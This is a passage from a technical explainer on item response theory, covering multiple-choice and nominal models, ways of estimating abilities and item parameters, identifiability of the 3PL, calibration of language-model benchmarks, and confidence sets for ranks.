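Neither the graded nor the nominal model accounts for guessing, and Samejima would use them only for tests whose instructions strongly discourage it. Samejima also objected to the 3PL's assumption that people either know the answer or pick at random, because finding a wrong option plausible takes some understanding.

The multiple-choice model makes room for both luck and plausible wrong options. Alongside the k options it has a hidden "don't know" state, with slope a₀ and intercept d₀, that becomes more likely as ability falls. People in that state choose at random, so each option receives 1/k of them:

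Pₕ(θ) = (exp(aₕθ + dₕ) + exp(a₀θ + d₀)/k) / (sum of exp(aⱼθ + dⱼ) over the k options and the "don't know" state)

The last column of the table above adds such a state to the same question, with slope −3 and intercept −2. At θ = −2 most people guess, and 20% choose A. At θ = −1 people know enough to find C or D attractive, and only 11% choose A. After that, the percentage choosing A rises with θ as usual.

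The dip is a serious complication because it breaks the assumption that more able people are more likely to answer each item correctly. Lee and Jo prove that a curve can dip only if people can reach the correct answer in at least two ways, in this case knowledge and luck. The dip may also explain low estimates of the 3PL's guessing parameter. Samejima notes that if few test takers have abilities below the dip, the curve looks as if it levels off below 1/k.

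The multiple-choice model also has a disadvantage in estimation because, like the 3PL, it does not guarantee a likelihood with a single peak for every pattern of answers, whereas the graded and nominal models do.

Thissen and Steinberg extended the model in 1984 by estimating the share of guessers who pick each option, since people who know nothing may still prefer some letters to others. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) applies a reformulated version to 13.88 million responses because the 3PL does not describe how strong the wrong options are.

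### How the models relate and what they cost

| Model | Parameters per item with k categories | With four categories | Order of categories | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 2 | 2 | right or wrong only | no |
| 3PL | 3 | 3 | right or wrong only | yes, rate estimated |
| Partial credit | k − 1 | 3 | needed beforehand | no |
| Graded response | k | 4 | needed beforehand | no |
| Nominal response | 2(k − 1) | 6 | estimated | no |
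| Samejima's multiple-choice, nominal version | 2k | 8 | estimated | yes, 1/k for each option |
| Thissen and Steinberg's | 3k − 1 | 11 | estimated | yes, shares estimated |

Samejima also added the "don't know" state to the graded response model. This version has k + 1 parameters, but the order of the categories must be known beforehand.

Some of these models are special cases or limits of others. With two categories, the graded and nominal models both reduce to the 2PL. The generalised partial credit model is a nominal model with evenly spaced slopes. Samejima's multiple-choice model approaches Bock's nominal model as the intercept of its "don't know" state goes to minus infinity.

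The graded response model is only approximately a special case of Bock's nominal model. Chen and colleagues treat it as one for practical purposes, with the nominal slopes spaced evenly at a, 2a and so on. Their example is a very sharp item with a = 8. With thresholds of −0.2 and 0.2, the graded model gives the three categories probabilities of 0.17, 0.66 and 0.17 at θ = 0, while the matching nominal model gives 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14. The approximation is worse for the flatter item with a = 2, where 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27 become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. A researcher who wants a graded model should therefore fit one rather than rely on the conversion.

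Samejima's model reduces to the 3PL only if guessers are the only people who choose wrong options, and even then its guessing parameter is fixed at 1/k, where k is the number of options. The 3PL can fit a lower guessing rate, so neither model is a special case of the other.

### Ranking wrong answers on a physics test

The FMCE has 47 questions with 361 options in all, and many of its wrong options match common beliefs about motion. Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019) used it in *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* to test whether some wrong answers are better than others. They started with 7,288 students who took the test before and after a physics course. After dropping answer sheets with three or more blank or unusable responses, they had 12,388 response sets, each containing one student's answers from one sitting.

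The researchers in this study first tried a plain nominal model, but it sometimes came out reversed, with correct answers linked to low ability. They then specified the correct option and used a nested model, in which a 2PL gives the chance of a correct answer and a nominal model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. To see how stable the slopes were, they refitted the nested model more than 100,000 times on random samples of 7,300 response sets. They called two options different if their slopes were at least 1.3 standard deviations apart across the samples, and equal if the gap was under 0.5 standard deviations. The upper threshold is lenient, because two bell curves 1.3 standard deviations apart still share about half their area.

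The results often made sense to a physicist. On the toy-car question, the highest-ranked wrong answer was a constant force in the wrong direction, which 3% chose, followed by a constant force of zero, which fewer than 1% chose. The most popular wrong answer, with 52%, ranked below both. Another question is about the net force on a car that is slowing down as it rolls up a ramp. The most popular wrong answer was a decreasing force up the ramp, and four less popular wrong answers ranked above it. Each of those four correctly has the force either pointing down the ramp or staying constant.

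In *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024) then removed the answer key and fitted Bock's plain nominal model to all the options. They fitted it 10,000 times, from different random starting values, to the same 12,388 response sets as before, and another 10,000 times to an independent set of 9,875. Both data sets were large enough for their rule of thumb of ten respondents per parameter, which for 722 parameters means at least 7,220 response sets.

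The correct option had the largest slope on all 47 questions in both data sets, so with this much data and a well-made test, the model can recover the answer key without being given it.

The order of the wrong options replicated much less well. On the original data, the plain model produced nearly the same order as the nested model, but this shows only that the two models agree, because the data were the same. On the independent data, the order changed for most questions. The most popular wrong answer ranked higher there on 45 of the 47 questions, and on seven of them it moved from last place, or a tie for last, to first among the wrong options. On another question, the order almost reversed. Only six questions, including the toy-car one, kept the same best wrong answer in every analysis.

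The researchers had expected disagreements only about rarely chosen options, whose slopes depend on a handful of students, but that pattern was the exception. Students in the second data set chose unpopular options more often, and when the researchers pooled the data, the resulting order resembled that of the second data set although the first was larger. They did not determine why. Their 10,000 refits from different starting values could not have revealed the disagreements, because such refits test whether the software finds the same answer each time, not whether another group of students would give it.

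Points for wrong answers may therefore not carry over from one population to another. On one FMCE question, half of the students in the original data chose the same wrong option. That option would earn the fewest points under one data set's slopes and the most points of any wrong answer under the other's.

### When to go beyond right and wrong

If the answers come with partial marks or ratings, a graded or partial credit model is nearly always the better choice. These models use the known order of the categories and add few parameters, whereas reducing the marks to right or wrong loses a lot of information about weaker respondents.

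The case is less clear for multiple-choice questions. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, collected the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. According to their fitted model, knowing which wrong option a language model preferred added 101% to the information in an average question. A ranking of the language models based only on their wrong answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the data, but some of that agreement is built in because the full data include the wrong answers.

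They also compared their rankings with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks language models by people's preferences between their replies. For the 48 language models on both lists, plain accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.866 with Arena. Bock's model did worse, at 0.831 when fitted to each language model's single answer and 0.766 when fitted to the probabilities it gave to all the options. An adapted version reached 0.920. It allows for differences in how confidently language models spread their probabilities, for a preference for certain answer positions, and for guessing on questions that are too hard. Human preferences are only a substitute for a true ranking, but the results suggest that wrong answers also reflect habits unrelated to ability. They also suggest that a nominal model can produce a worse ranking than a simple count of correct answers if it doesn't account for those habits.

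The number of respondents often determines which model to choose. Smith and colleagues suggest about 20 students for every option, so a 30-question test with four options per question would need about 2,400 students. AI models are a partial exception, because researchers can often get a probability for every option instead of a single chosen letter, which provides more data per respondent.

With enough respondents, the nominal or multiple-choice model is most useful when many people get many questions wrong and the wrong options attract people of different ability. It also works when nobody has the answer key, because its input is the letter each person chose. In an exam with consequences for the test-takers, it is hard to justify ranking Jude above Kira. An examiner could use wrong answers only to break ties in raw score.

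Before using the slopes, a researcher should estimate them separately for groups from different sources, such as different schools, rather than for random halves of one group. Smith and colleagues' two data sets gave different results because the students in each answered differently, and comparing random halves of either set would not have shown this.

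## Estimating abilities and item parameters

The scoring equations in the last two sections take the difficulties and discriminations as given, but for a new test nobody knows them. If we knew the abilities, fitting an item would be an ordinary logistic regression of right and wrong answers on ability. With only the response matrix, we have to estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from the same answers.

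An item that 80% of a group got right may be easy, or the group may be strong. The group's answers to other items can help distinguish these explanations, but only if the tests being compared share some items or people. If one class takes test A and another takes test B, with no item or student in common, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which class is more able.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

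Even with complete overlap, the scale has no natural zero or unit. If we subtract a number m from every ability and difficulty, divide the results by s, and multiply every discrimination by s, the product a(θ − b) stays the same for every person and item, and so does every probability. For example, someone with θ = 1.5 has a 73% chance of answering an item with a = 1 and b = 0.5 correctly. With m = 0.5 and s = 2, these values become θ = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, and the chance is still 73%.

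The researcher therefore has to fix the scale by convention, either by setting the respondents' mean ability to 0 and standard deviation to 1, or by setting one item's difficulty to 0 and discrimination to 1. Under the first convention, adding ten strong respondents lowers everyone else's ability estimates but does not change their order.

Requiring discriminations to be positive also fixes the direction of the scale. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with that constraint, the 2PL determines the order of the abilities if they are not all equal and at least one item discriminates. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that the choice of scale is the only ambiguity in the 2PL unless some discriminations are zero or all abilities are equal.

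### Joint maximum likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood finds the abilities and item parameters that together make the response matrix most probable. The software starts from rough ability estimates, such as rescaled raw scores, and fits each item's parameters to them. It then re-estimates each ability from the fitted items, resets the scale, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

This method has a weakness: every new respondent adds another unknown ability to estimate. With a fixed number of items, the estimated difficulties do not approach the true ones, however many people take the test. Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem.

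Joint maximum likelihood can get item difficulties wrong even with a million respondents. For example, a Rasch test with two items of difficulty −0.5 and 0.5 has a true gap of 1. People who got both items right, or both wrong, provide no information about the gap. Among people with exactly one right answer, σ(1) = 73% got the easier item right, whatever their abilities. Joint maximum likelihood gives all of these people the same ability, halfway between the two estimated difficulties. Someone with that ability gets the easier item right with probability σ(half the estimated gap), which equals 73% only if the estimated gap is 2.

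With I items, the estimated difficulties are too spread out by a factor of roughly I/(I − 1), so the spread is about 25% too large for five items and 1% too large for a hundred. This doesn't change a Rasch ranking if everyone answered the same items, but it can if they answered different ones. Suppose one student gets three of four easy items right (difficulty b = −1) and another gets one of four hard items right (b = 1). Their estimated abilities are 0.10 and −0.10. If the difficulties are stretched by a fifth, to −1.2 and 1.2, the estimates become −0.10 and 0.10, and the second student ranks above the first.

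### Conditional maximum likelihood

The 73% in the two-item example does not depend on anyone's ability. Conditional maximum likelihood uses this fact by comparing only people with the same raw score and looking at which items they got right. The abilities cancel out of these comparisons, leaving only the difficulties. If 146 people got only the easier item right and 54 got only the harder one right, the estimated difficulty gap is ln(146/54), or about 1, which is correct. On longer tests, the software adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching each score.

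The estimated item difficulties approach the true values as respondents are added, whatever the distribution of abilities. Each person's ability is then estimated from their raw score.

The method works only for the Rasch model and its relatives. In the 2PL, the score that contains all the information about ability is weighted by the discriminations, so grouping people by that score requires knowing the discriminations first.

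### Marginal maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

Marginal maximum likelihood treats people as random draws from a population, usually with a standard normal distribution of ability. It averages over each person's possible abilities instead of estimating them. This leaves only the item parameters to estimate, and because their number stays the same as respondents are added, the estimates are consistent. Noventa, Ye and colleagues note in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* (2024) that practitioners generally prefer to treat people as random draws.

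The usual software relies on the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, in a form that Bock and Murray Aitkin published in 1981:

1. Choose a grid of ability levels, weight each level by its share of the population, and guess starting values for the items.
2. For each respondent, multiply the weight of each level by the probability of their row of answers at that level, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This divides the respondent among the levels.
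3. Add up these fractions of people to get, for each item and level, an expected number of respondents and an expected number of right answers.
4. Fit each item's curve to these expected counts, as if somebody had observed the levels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the item parameters stop changing.

The two ability levels in the first section's class of five students are already a small grid. Ana's odds of 0.60 mean that she counts as 0.38 of a stronger student and 0.62 of a weaker one. The stronger fractions for Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli are 0.03, 0.92, 0.24 and 0.41. The fractions of the four students who answered item 1 add up to 1.56 stronger students with 1.54 right answers, so the item's new success rate for stronger students is 98%. The same calculation for weaker students gives 60%.

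For item 4, a hard item, the rates change from 60% and 25% to 78% and 72%. The item now barely separates the two levels, because Ben and Eli, whose other answers suggest low ability, both got it right. If the levels are at θ = −1 and θ = 1, its discrimination falls from 0.75 to 0.16, and its difficulty goes from 0.46 to about −7. That difficulty is absurd for the hardest kind of question, and it arises because a nearly flat curve reaches 50% only very far from the students' abilities. Five students are far too few to calibrate a test, meaning to estimate its item parameters.

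Each round of the algorithm improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The method's drawback is that it requires an assumption about the population, which matters most for groups that are not a sample from any particular population, such as the AI models on a leaderboard.

### Bayesian sampling and variational inference

A Bayesian analysis puts a prior distribution on every unknown, including the item parameters, and computes the posterior distribution, which combines the priors with the data. No formula gives the posterior, so a computer draws thousands of samples from it. Each sample is a complete set of abilities and item parameters, so the spread of the samples shows the uncertainty in all of them together. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, rate such methods as the most accurate but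 far too slow for large data sets, because the amount of computation grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns.

Priors keep estimates within reasonable bounds when data are scarce, but they do not make up for data that cannot determine a parameter. *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* (San Martín, Rolin and Castro, 2013) explains that software will still report a posterior for such a parameter, but that the data affect this posterior only through the quantities they do determine.

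Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher chooses a simple family of distributions, such as a normal curve for each ability, and the computer adjusts the centres and widths until the curves are as close as possible to the posterior. Wu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the centre and width directly from a person's answers, and report speedups of up to 200 times. A new respondent then needs no new optimisation, but some accuracy is lost because the same network is used for everyone.

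| Method | Models | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum likelihood | any | simple and fast on long tests | inconsistent on short tests |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | Rasch family | no assumption about the population | unusable for the 2PL and 3PL |
| Marginal maximum likelihood | any | consistent as respondents are added | assumes a distribution of ability |
| Bayesian sampling | any | shows the uncertainty of everything together | slow |
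| Variational inference | any | fast on very large data | approximate, and quality varies |

The accuracy of variational inference depends on the implementation. Qu and colleagues tested the Python package py-irt, which uses a different variational algorithm from Wu and colleagues'. In simulations it was so much less accurate than the alternatives that Qu and colleagues left it out of their tests on real benchmarks.

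### Scoring a respondent

Once the items are calibrated, each respondent needs a single number. Maximum likelihood uses only the respondent's answers. The other common choices multiply the likelihood by the population distribution and then take either the highest point of the result (the posterior mode) or its average (the posterior mean). For a Rasch test with four items of difficulty 0 and a standard normal population, the estimates are:

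| Right answers | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mode | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no finite value | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.10 | −0.51 | −0.53 |
| 0 | no finite value | −1.04 | −1.10 |

The posterior estimates lie closer to 0 because the population is centred there and four answers provide little evidence to move them away. In the 1PL and 2PL, all three methods give the same ranking of people who answered the same items.

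Maximum likelihood and the posterior mode can rank people differently when they answered different numbers of items. Suppose one person gets three of four items right and another gets seven of ten, all with difficulty 0. Maximum likelihood ranks the first person higher, at 1.10 against 0.85. The posterior mode ranks the second higher, at 0.58 against 0.51, because ten answers pull the estimate further from 0 than four do. The posterior mode is the better guess if both people come from the same population. In a competition, though, someone who answered fewer questions could fairly object to being ranked lower for that reason.

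A perfect score has no finite maximum likelihood estimate because a higher ability always makes it more probable, and a score of zero has the same problem in reverse. Some ways of dealing with this are safer than others:

- Using the posterior mode or mean for everybody is safe. Using it only for the people with perfect scores is a mistake. In the table, a perfect score would then get 1.04 and rank below three out of four, at 1.10.
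- Weighted likelihood, a correction that reduces the bias of maximum likelihood, also gives finite values. Here it gives 2.20 for a perfect score and 0.85 for three out of four.
- If everyone answered the same items, the researcher can simply put perfect scores in a tie for first place.

The same remedies work for Ben, whose 3PL likelihood kept rising at lower values of ability. With a standard normal prior on ability, his posterior mode is −0.86 and Ana's is −0.13.

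An item that everybody got right, or everybody got wrong, has no finite difficulty estimate either. Dropping it does not change the ranking of people who all answered it.

### Why the guessing parameter is hard to estimate

Few respondents, if any, have such low ability that they can only guess. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that any estimate of c is therefore an extrapolation.

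For example, one item has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, and another has a = 0.86, b = −0.5 and c = 0.

| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with c = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Chance of success with c = 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The two items differ by half a unit in difficulty and only one allows for guessing, yet from θ = −1 upwards their curves differ by at most about two percentage points. Telling them apart at θ = −1 would take roughly 2,000 respondents of exactly that ability. Noventa and colleagues list warnings about this problem going back to 1982, when David Thissen and Howard Wainer wrote that estimating the guessing parameter c can "wreak havoc" with the difficulties.

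*An Anchored Logistic Family* finds that the estimate of a guessing-like parameter depends less on the prior when more people take the test, but not when the test has more items. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 64,000 respondents reduced this dependence from 0.310 to 0.033. Increasing the test from 4 to 40 items left it almost unchanged (0.231 and 0.232), although it made the ability estimates of weak examinees much more precise. These figures come from the paper's own model, in which ability has a lowest possible value. In a matched comparison, the 3PL's estimate depended on the prior more (0.140 against 0.103). The paper recommends not estimating the parameter for items that more than about 90% of examinees get right. Researchers can instead fix it at one over the number of options or use the 2PL.

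### Is the 3PL identified?

A parameter is identified if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. An unidentified parameter is a worse problem than an imprecisely estimated one, because no amount of data can determine it.

Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, showed that the 3PL has this problem when all items have the same discrimination. With a = 1, choose a suitable small number r and replace the parameters as follows:

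θ* = ln(e^θ + r), b* = ln(e^b − r), c* = (c·e^b − r) / (e^b − r)

Every probability stays the same. In the 3PL for the class of five, the easy items had b = −1, the hard ones had b = 1, and all had c = 0.25. With r = 0.092, the easy items get b = −1.29 and c = 0, and the hard ones get b = 0.97 and c = 0.22. No set of answers can show whether students guess on every item, as the original parameters imply, or never guess on the easy ones, as the new parameters imply.

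Maris and Bechger illustrate this with two imaginary psychometricians, George and Frederick, who analyse the same test, on which a Rasch model predicts more very low scores than were observed. George keeps the Rasch model and concludes that the weakest students never took the test. Frederick fits a 3PL with a normally distributed population and concludes that students guess. Both models fit perfectly, so Maris and Bechger suggest changing the test to decide between them, for instance by letting students tick "don't know".

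San Martín, Rolin and Castro showed that when discriminations are equal, the ambiguity disappears if one item's guessing parameter is fixed at 0, along with the usual choices for the scale. In practice this requires an item that nobody can answer correctly by guessing, such as an open-ended question.

Whether the full 3PL, with different discriminations, is identified took longer to settle. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, Tuerlinckx and González, 2014) gives a theorem for the case where each ability is a fixed unknown instead of a draw from a population. It concludes that the item parameters are not identified, have no empirical interpretation and cannot be estimated consistently. An *Erratum* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2015) corrected a misprint in one of the theorem's two conclusions. The corrected theorem states that, with at least three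 respondents and the first item fixed at a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the abilities are identified but the other items' parameters are not.

The first half is easy to verify, because with those values the chance of success on item 1 is σ(θ), which determines θ. The second half turned out to be wrong. According to Noventa and colleagues, H. Wu showed in 2016 that the 3PL is identified, apart from the usual choice of scale, if at least two items have different discriminations and at least four people have different abilities. Ogasawara later showed that these conditions are also necessary. Four people and two items give eight probabilities, which matches the model's eight free parameters (four abilities and six item parameters, minus two for the choice of scale).

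The 2024 analysis by Noventa and colleagues derives the old and new results from a single trade-off between guessing and the rest of the curve. An alternative set of parameters must satisfy e^(a*θ*) = e^(aθ) + λ for some λ, where a is the item's discrimination and θ* is the person's new ability. Each person can have only one θ*, but two items with different discriminations would require different values unless λ = 0. The ambiguity of Maris and Bechger returns if all discriminations are equal. It also returns if everybody has the same ability, a case that van der Linden and Barrett had described in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (2016).

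The argument also applies when abilities are drawn from a population, a case in which Noventa and colleagues knew of no earlier results on the 3PL. By their count, the model then needs at least four items, because three items give only seven independent response-pattern probabilities for nine unknowns.

So the 3PL is identified in principle. When the discriminations are similar but not equal, however, the model is close to the unidentified case, and very different parameters fit almost equally well.

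### Why people can still be in the right order

Poor item parameters can still give a good ranking. In Maris and Bechger's example, the new ability ln(e^θ + r) rises whenever θ does, so George and Frederick rank all the students identically even though they disagree about guessing and about whether a given student's ability exceeds an item's difficulty.

Similarly, parameters that are identified but imprecise can still give accurate ability estimates. Scoring uses only the height of each item's curve near the respondent's ability, where errors in a, b and c often offset each other. If 20 items all follow the curve above with c = 0.2, someone who gets 14 right has an estimated ability of 0.51 with the true parameters and 0.49 with the wrong ones (a = 0.86, b = −0.5, c = 0). For someone who gets only 5 right, the estimates are −2.71 and −1.78, so the error is large only among the weakest people.

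Each ability estimate also uses many items, so independent errors in the item parameters partly average out. Errors that shift some people's estimates in the same direction, but not other people's, do not. If people answered different items and the difficulties of one set are overestimated, everyone who took that set ranks too high. Overestimating an item's discrimination similarly favours people who happen to be good at that item.

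### How many respondents are enough

The precision of item estimates can be calculated from the information in the data. The table gives approximate standard errors for one item when respondents' abilities follow a standard normal distribution. The calculation treats the abilities as known, so the standard errors in a real calibration are larger.

| Model and true parameters | Parameter | 100 respondents | 1,000 respondents | 10,000 respondents |
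|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL (a = 1, b = 0) | a | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| | b | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3PL (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2) | a | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| | b | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| | c | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Graded response (a = 2, thresholds −0.5 and 0.5) | a | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| | each threshold | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the difficulty estimate b is five times as large in the 3PL as in the 2PL. Almost all of the difference comes from not knowing the guessing parameter c. If c were known to be 0.2, the standard error of b would fall from 0.35 to 0.09. Not knowing a and b also removes 94% of the information the answers would otherwise provide about c.

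The graded response model has as many parameters here as the 3PL, but they are much easier to estimate. Its thresholds fall within the range of the respondents' abilities, so every answer helps estimate them. A hundred respondents are enough to estimate each threshold to within about 0.14.

Researchers can check how well they can estimate abilities and item parameters from their own data with a parameter-recovery simulation, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) does for language models that mark short answers. They fit the model, generate a new response matrix from the fitted parameters, refit the model to that matrix, put both sets of estimates on the same scale, and compare them. For a ranking, the most useful comparison is the rank correlation between the two sets of abilities. A good result shows only that the method works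 if the model is right and the true parameters resemble the fitted ones.

### Calibrating with language models as respondents

AI benchmarks usually have many items and few test-takers, the reverse of most tests of people. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, reports that Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well. This agrees with the information calculation, which gives a standard error of about 0.48 for the discrimination of a 2PL item with a true value of 1 and 30 test-takers. With an error that large, an average item could look useless or twice as discriminating as it is.

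The incidental parameter problem also shifts from the item parameters to the abilities when 30 language models answer thousands of questions. Each new question adds unknown parameters, so the estimated abilities do not approach their true values. In the Rasch model, this only stretches the differences between abilities by a factor of about 30/29, so their order stays the same. In the 2PL, the order may change, because the estimated item weights partly reflect chance in the same 30 models' answers.

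*Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, fits a 1PL, estimating only difficulties and abilities. It does this for 69 language models on 198 science questions, 46 models on 63 word puzzles, and 55 models on 350 items from a benchmark for AI judges. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits a 2PL with priors that limit extreme item parameters. It treats safe responses as right answers and scores each language model by the posterior mode of its ability. The estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each of its eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discriminations for all eight. Some of that variation is probably noise, since estimates from few respondents spread more widely than the true values.

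Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, get more data from each respondent by using the option probabilities that many language models provide. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, they enter 0.7 in the response matrix instead of a 1 or a 0, and the 2PL equations work as before. The same matrix can include models that provide only their answers.

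They tested this on simulated data with known parameters, repeating each setting 100 times:

- Item errors shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, which they varied from 25 to 1,000. Ability errors shrank with the square root of the number of items, over the same range. Halving either error therefore takes four times as much data.
- Adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 respondents with right-or-wrong answers.
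- Adding right-or-wrong respondents to a group with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers equal weight.
- In both cases the ability estimates of the original respondents changed little.

The advantage of probabilities depends on how noisy they are, and the researchers set the noise level themselves. They also assumed that the two kinds of answer agree on average, but real data contradicted this.

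The real data were results on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers combined 6,465 language models with probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 with right-or-wrong answers from Stanford's HELM project, and 22 in both. Those 22 tended to get higher abilities from their HELM answers than from their probabilities. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 on that question in the Open LLM Leaderboard data and 1 in the HELM data. In a combined ranking, models with only HELM answers would therefore tend to rank too high.

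The 6,544 entries are also not independent respondents, since many are variants of the same few models. In a plot of ability against average probability for one subject, models derived from Mistral formed a separate branch. Questioning the same model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add new respondents.

Some items were uninformative even with thousands of entries. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. A ranking for mathematics therefore depends on about half of the questions.

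Qu and colleagues developed a faster form of joint maximum likelihood, which replaces the likelihood at each step with a simpler curve that can be optimised almost instantly. They fitted a 2PL to 2,211 language models on six benchmarks of 541 to 12,032 questions. Their program was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. The widely used R package mirt, which relies on the EM algorithm, failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks. Questions that nearly every language model gets right, or nearly every one gets wrong, are a common cause of such failures.

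They also fitted 140 language models on 500 mathematics problems. Across all seven benchmarks, the more the estimated discriminations varied, the less the 2PL ranking agreed with plain accuracy. That pattern would appear whether the variation is real or comes from estimation error. On the mathematics problems, the calculation above gives a standard error of at least 0.22 for an item with a discrimination of 1, so some of the disagreement there is probably noise. With 2,211 models the minimum is 0.06, which makes noise a less likely explanation, though the effective number of respondents is smaller because the models are related.

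## Turning ability estimates into a ranking

Sorting respondents by their ability estimates gives a ranking, but the order looks equally definite whether neighbours differ by two units of ability or two hundredths. A useful ranking therefore needs a measure of the uncertainty in each estimate and in the resulting ranks.

### Item information and the standard error

An item's information at ability θ is the squared slope of its item response function divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the answer. For the 2PL this simplifies to

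I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

Local independence lets us add the information from different items. The standard error of a maximum likelihood ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

An item with a = 1 is most informative for someone whose ability equals its difficulty. That person has an even chance of success, so the information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Twenty such items provide 5 units of information, so the standard error is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

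Suppose two respondents whose true abilities differ by 0.5 each answer 20 such items. The difference between their estimates has a standard error of √2 × 0.45 = 0.63, so the true gap is 0.79 standard errors. The probability that the estimates come out in the right order is, coincidentally, also about 0.79. That figure ignores ties, which can occur because with equal discriminations the order depends only on raw scores. The more able respondent scores higher 74% of the time, lower 17% and the same 9%. Raising the approximate probability to 0.95 takes about 87 items.

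| Items, all with a = 1 | Information per item | Standard error with 20 items | Chance of the right order, abilities 0.5 apart | Items needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the respondent's level | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 87 |
| One unit too easy or too hard | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 111 |
| Two units too easy or too hard | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 207 |
| At the respondent's level, c = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 130 |
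| Two units too hard, c = 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 639 |

The last two rows use the 3PL formula, where information is a² × ((P − c)/(1 − c))² × (1 − P)/P. Guessing removes a third of the information from items at the respondent's own level and two thirds from items two units too hard. A hard multiple-choice test therefore gives little information about the order of its weakest takers.

Higher discrimination helps only near an item's difficulty. At its difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information, as much as four items with a = 1. At abilities two units away, it provides 0.07, less than the 0.10 from an item with a = 1. Hard items are therefore better for separating the best few respondents, even if easier items have higher discrimination.

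These errors add up over a whole list. Thirty students form 435 pairs. If their abilities follow a standard normal distribution and each student answers 20 items matched to their ability, about 58 of those pairs are in the wrong order. With 87 items each, about 29 pairs are.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A standard error describes one estimate, but a rank depends on everyone else's estimates as well. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, construct confidence sets for ranks by looking at differences. To find the possible ranks of one respondent:

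1. Compute the difference between this respondent's estimate and everybody else's, with the standard error of each difference.
2. Put a confidence interval around each difference, wide enough that all of them together contain the true differences with 95% probability.
3. Count the people who are clearly above the respondent (the whole interval is on one side of zero) and the people who are clearly below.
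4. The best possible rank is one plus the number of people clearly above. The worst is the total number of people minus the number clearly below.

Five people have ability estimates, each with a standard error of 0.45. With four comparisons at once, the difference between two estimates has to exceed 2.44 times the standard error of that difference, instead of the usual 1.96 times, so the threshold here is 1.54.

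| Person | Estimate | Clearly above | Clearly below | 95% confidence set for the rank | Posterior probability of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lev | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 79% |
| Mia | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 19% |
| Noor | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2% |
| Otto | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 5 | under 1% |
| Pia | −1.4 | 3 | 0 | 4 to 5 | under 1% |

Each of these sets is marginal, meaning it contains that one person's true rank with 95% probability. Simultaneous sets contain all the true ranks at once with 95% probability, so they must be at least as wide. Here the required difference rises from 1.54 to 1.73, which changes none of the sets. Lev would want a marginal set, but a reader who wants to draw conclusions about the whole list needs simultaneous ones. A third kind of set lists everyone who cannot be ruled out of the top three based on the data.

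A simpler approach is to resample the data many times, rank the respondents in every resample and report each one's range of ranks. The OECD has published ranges of this kind for PISA. Mogstad and colleagues prove that these ranges can miss the true rank too often when there are more than two competitors and some of them are close together. Suppose 37 countries are almost level and one is slightly ahead. Its estimate can easily land in the middle of the group by chance. Resampling starts from that estimate, so the country rarely comes first in the resamples, and the reported range leaves out its true rank.

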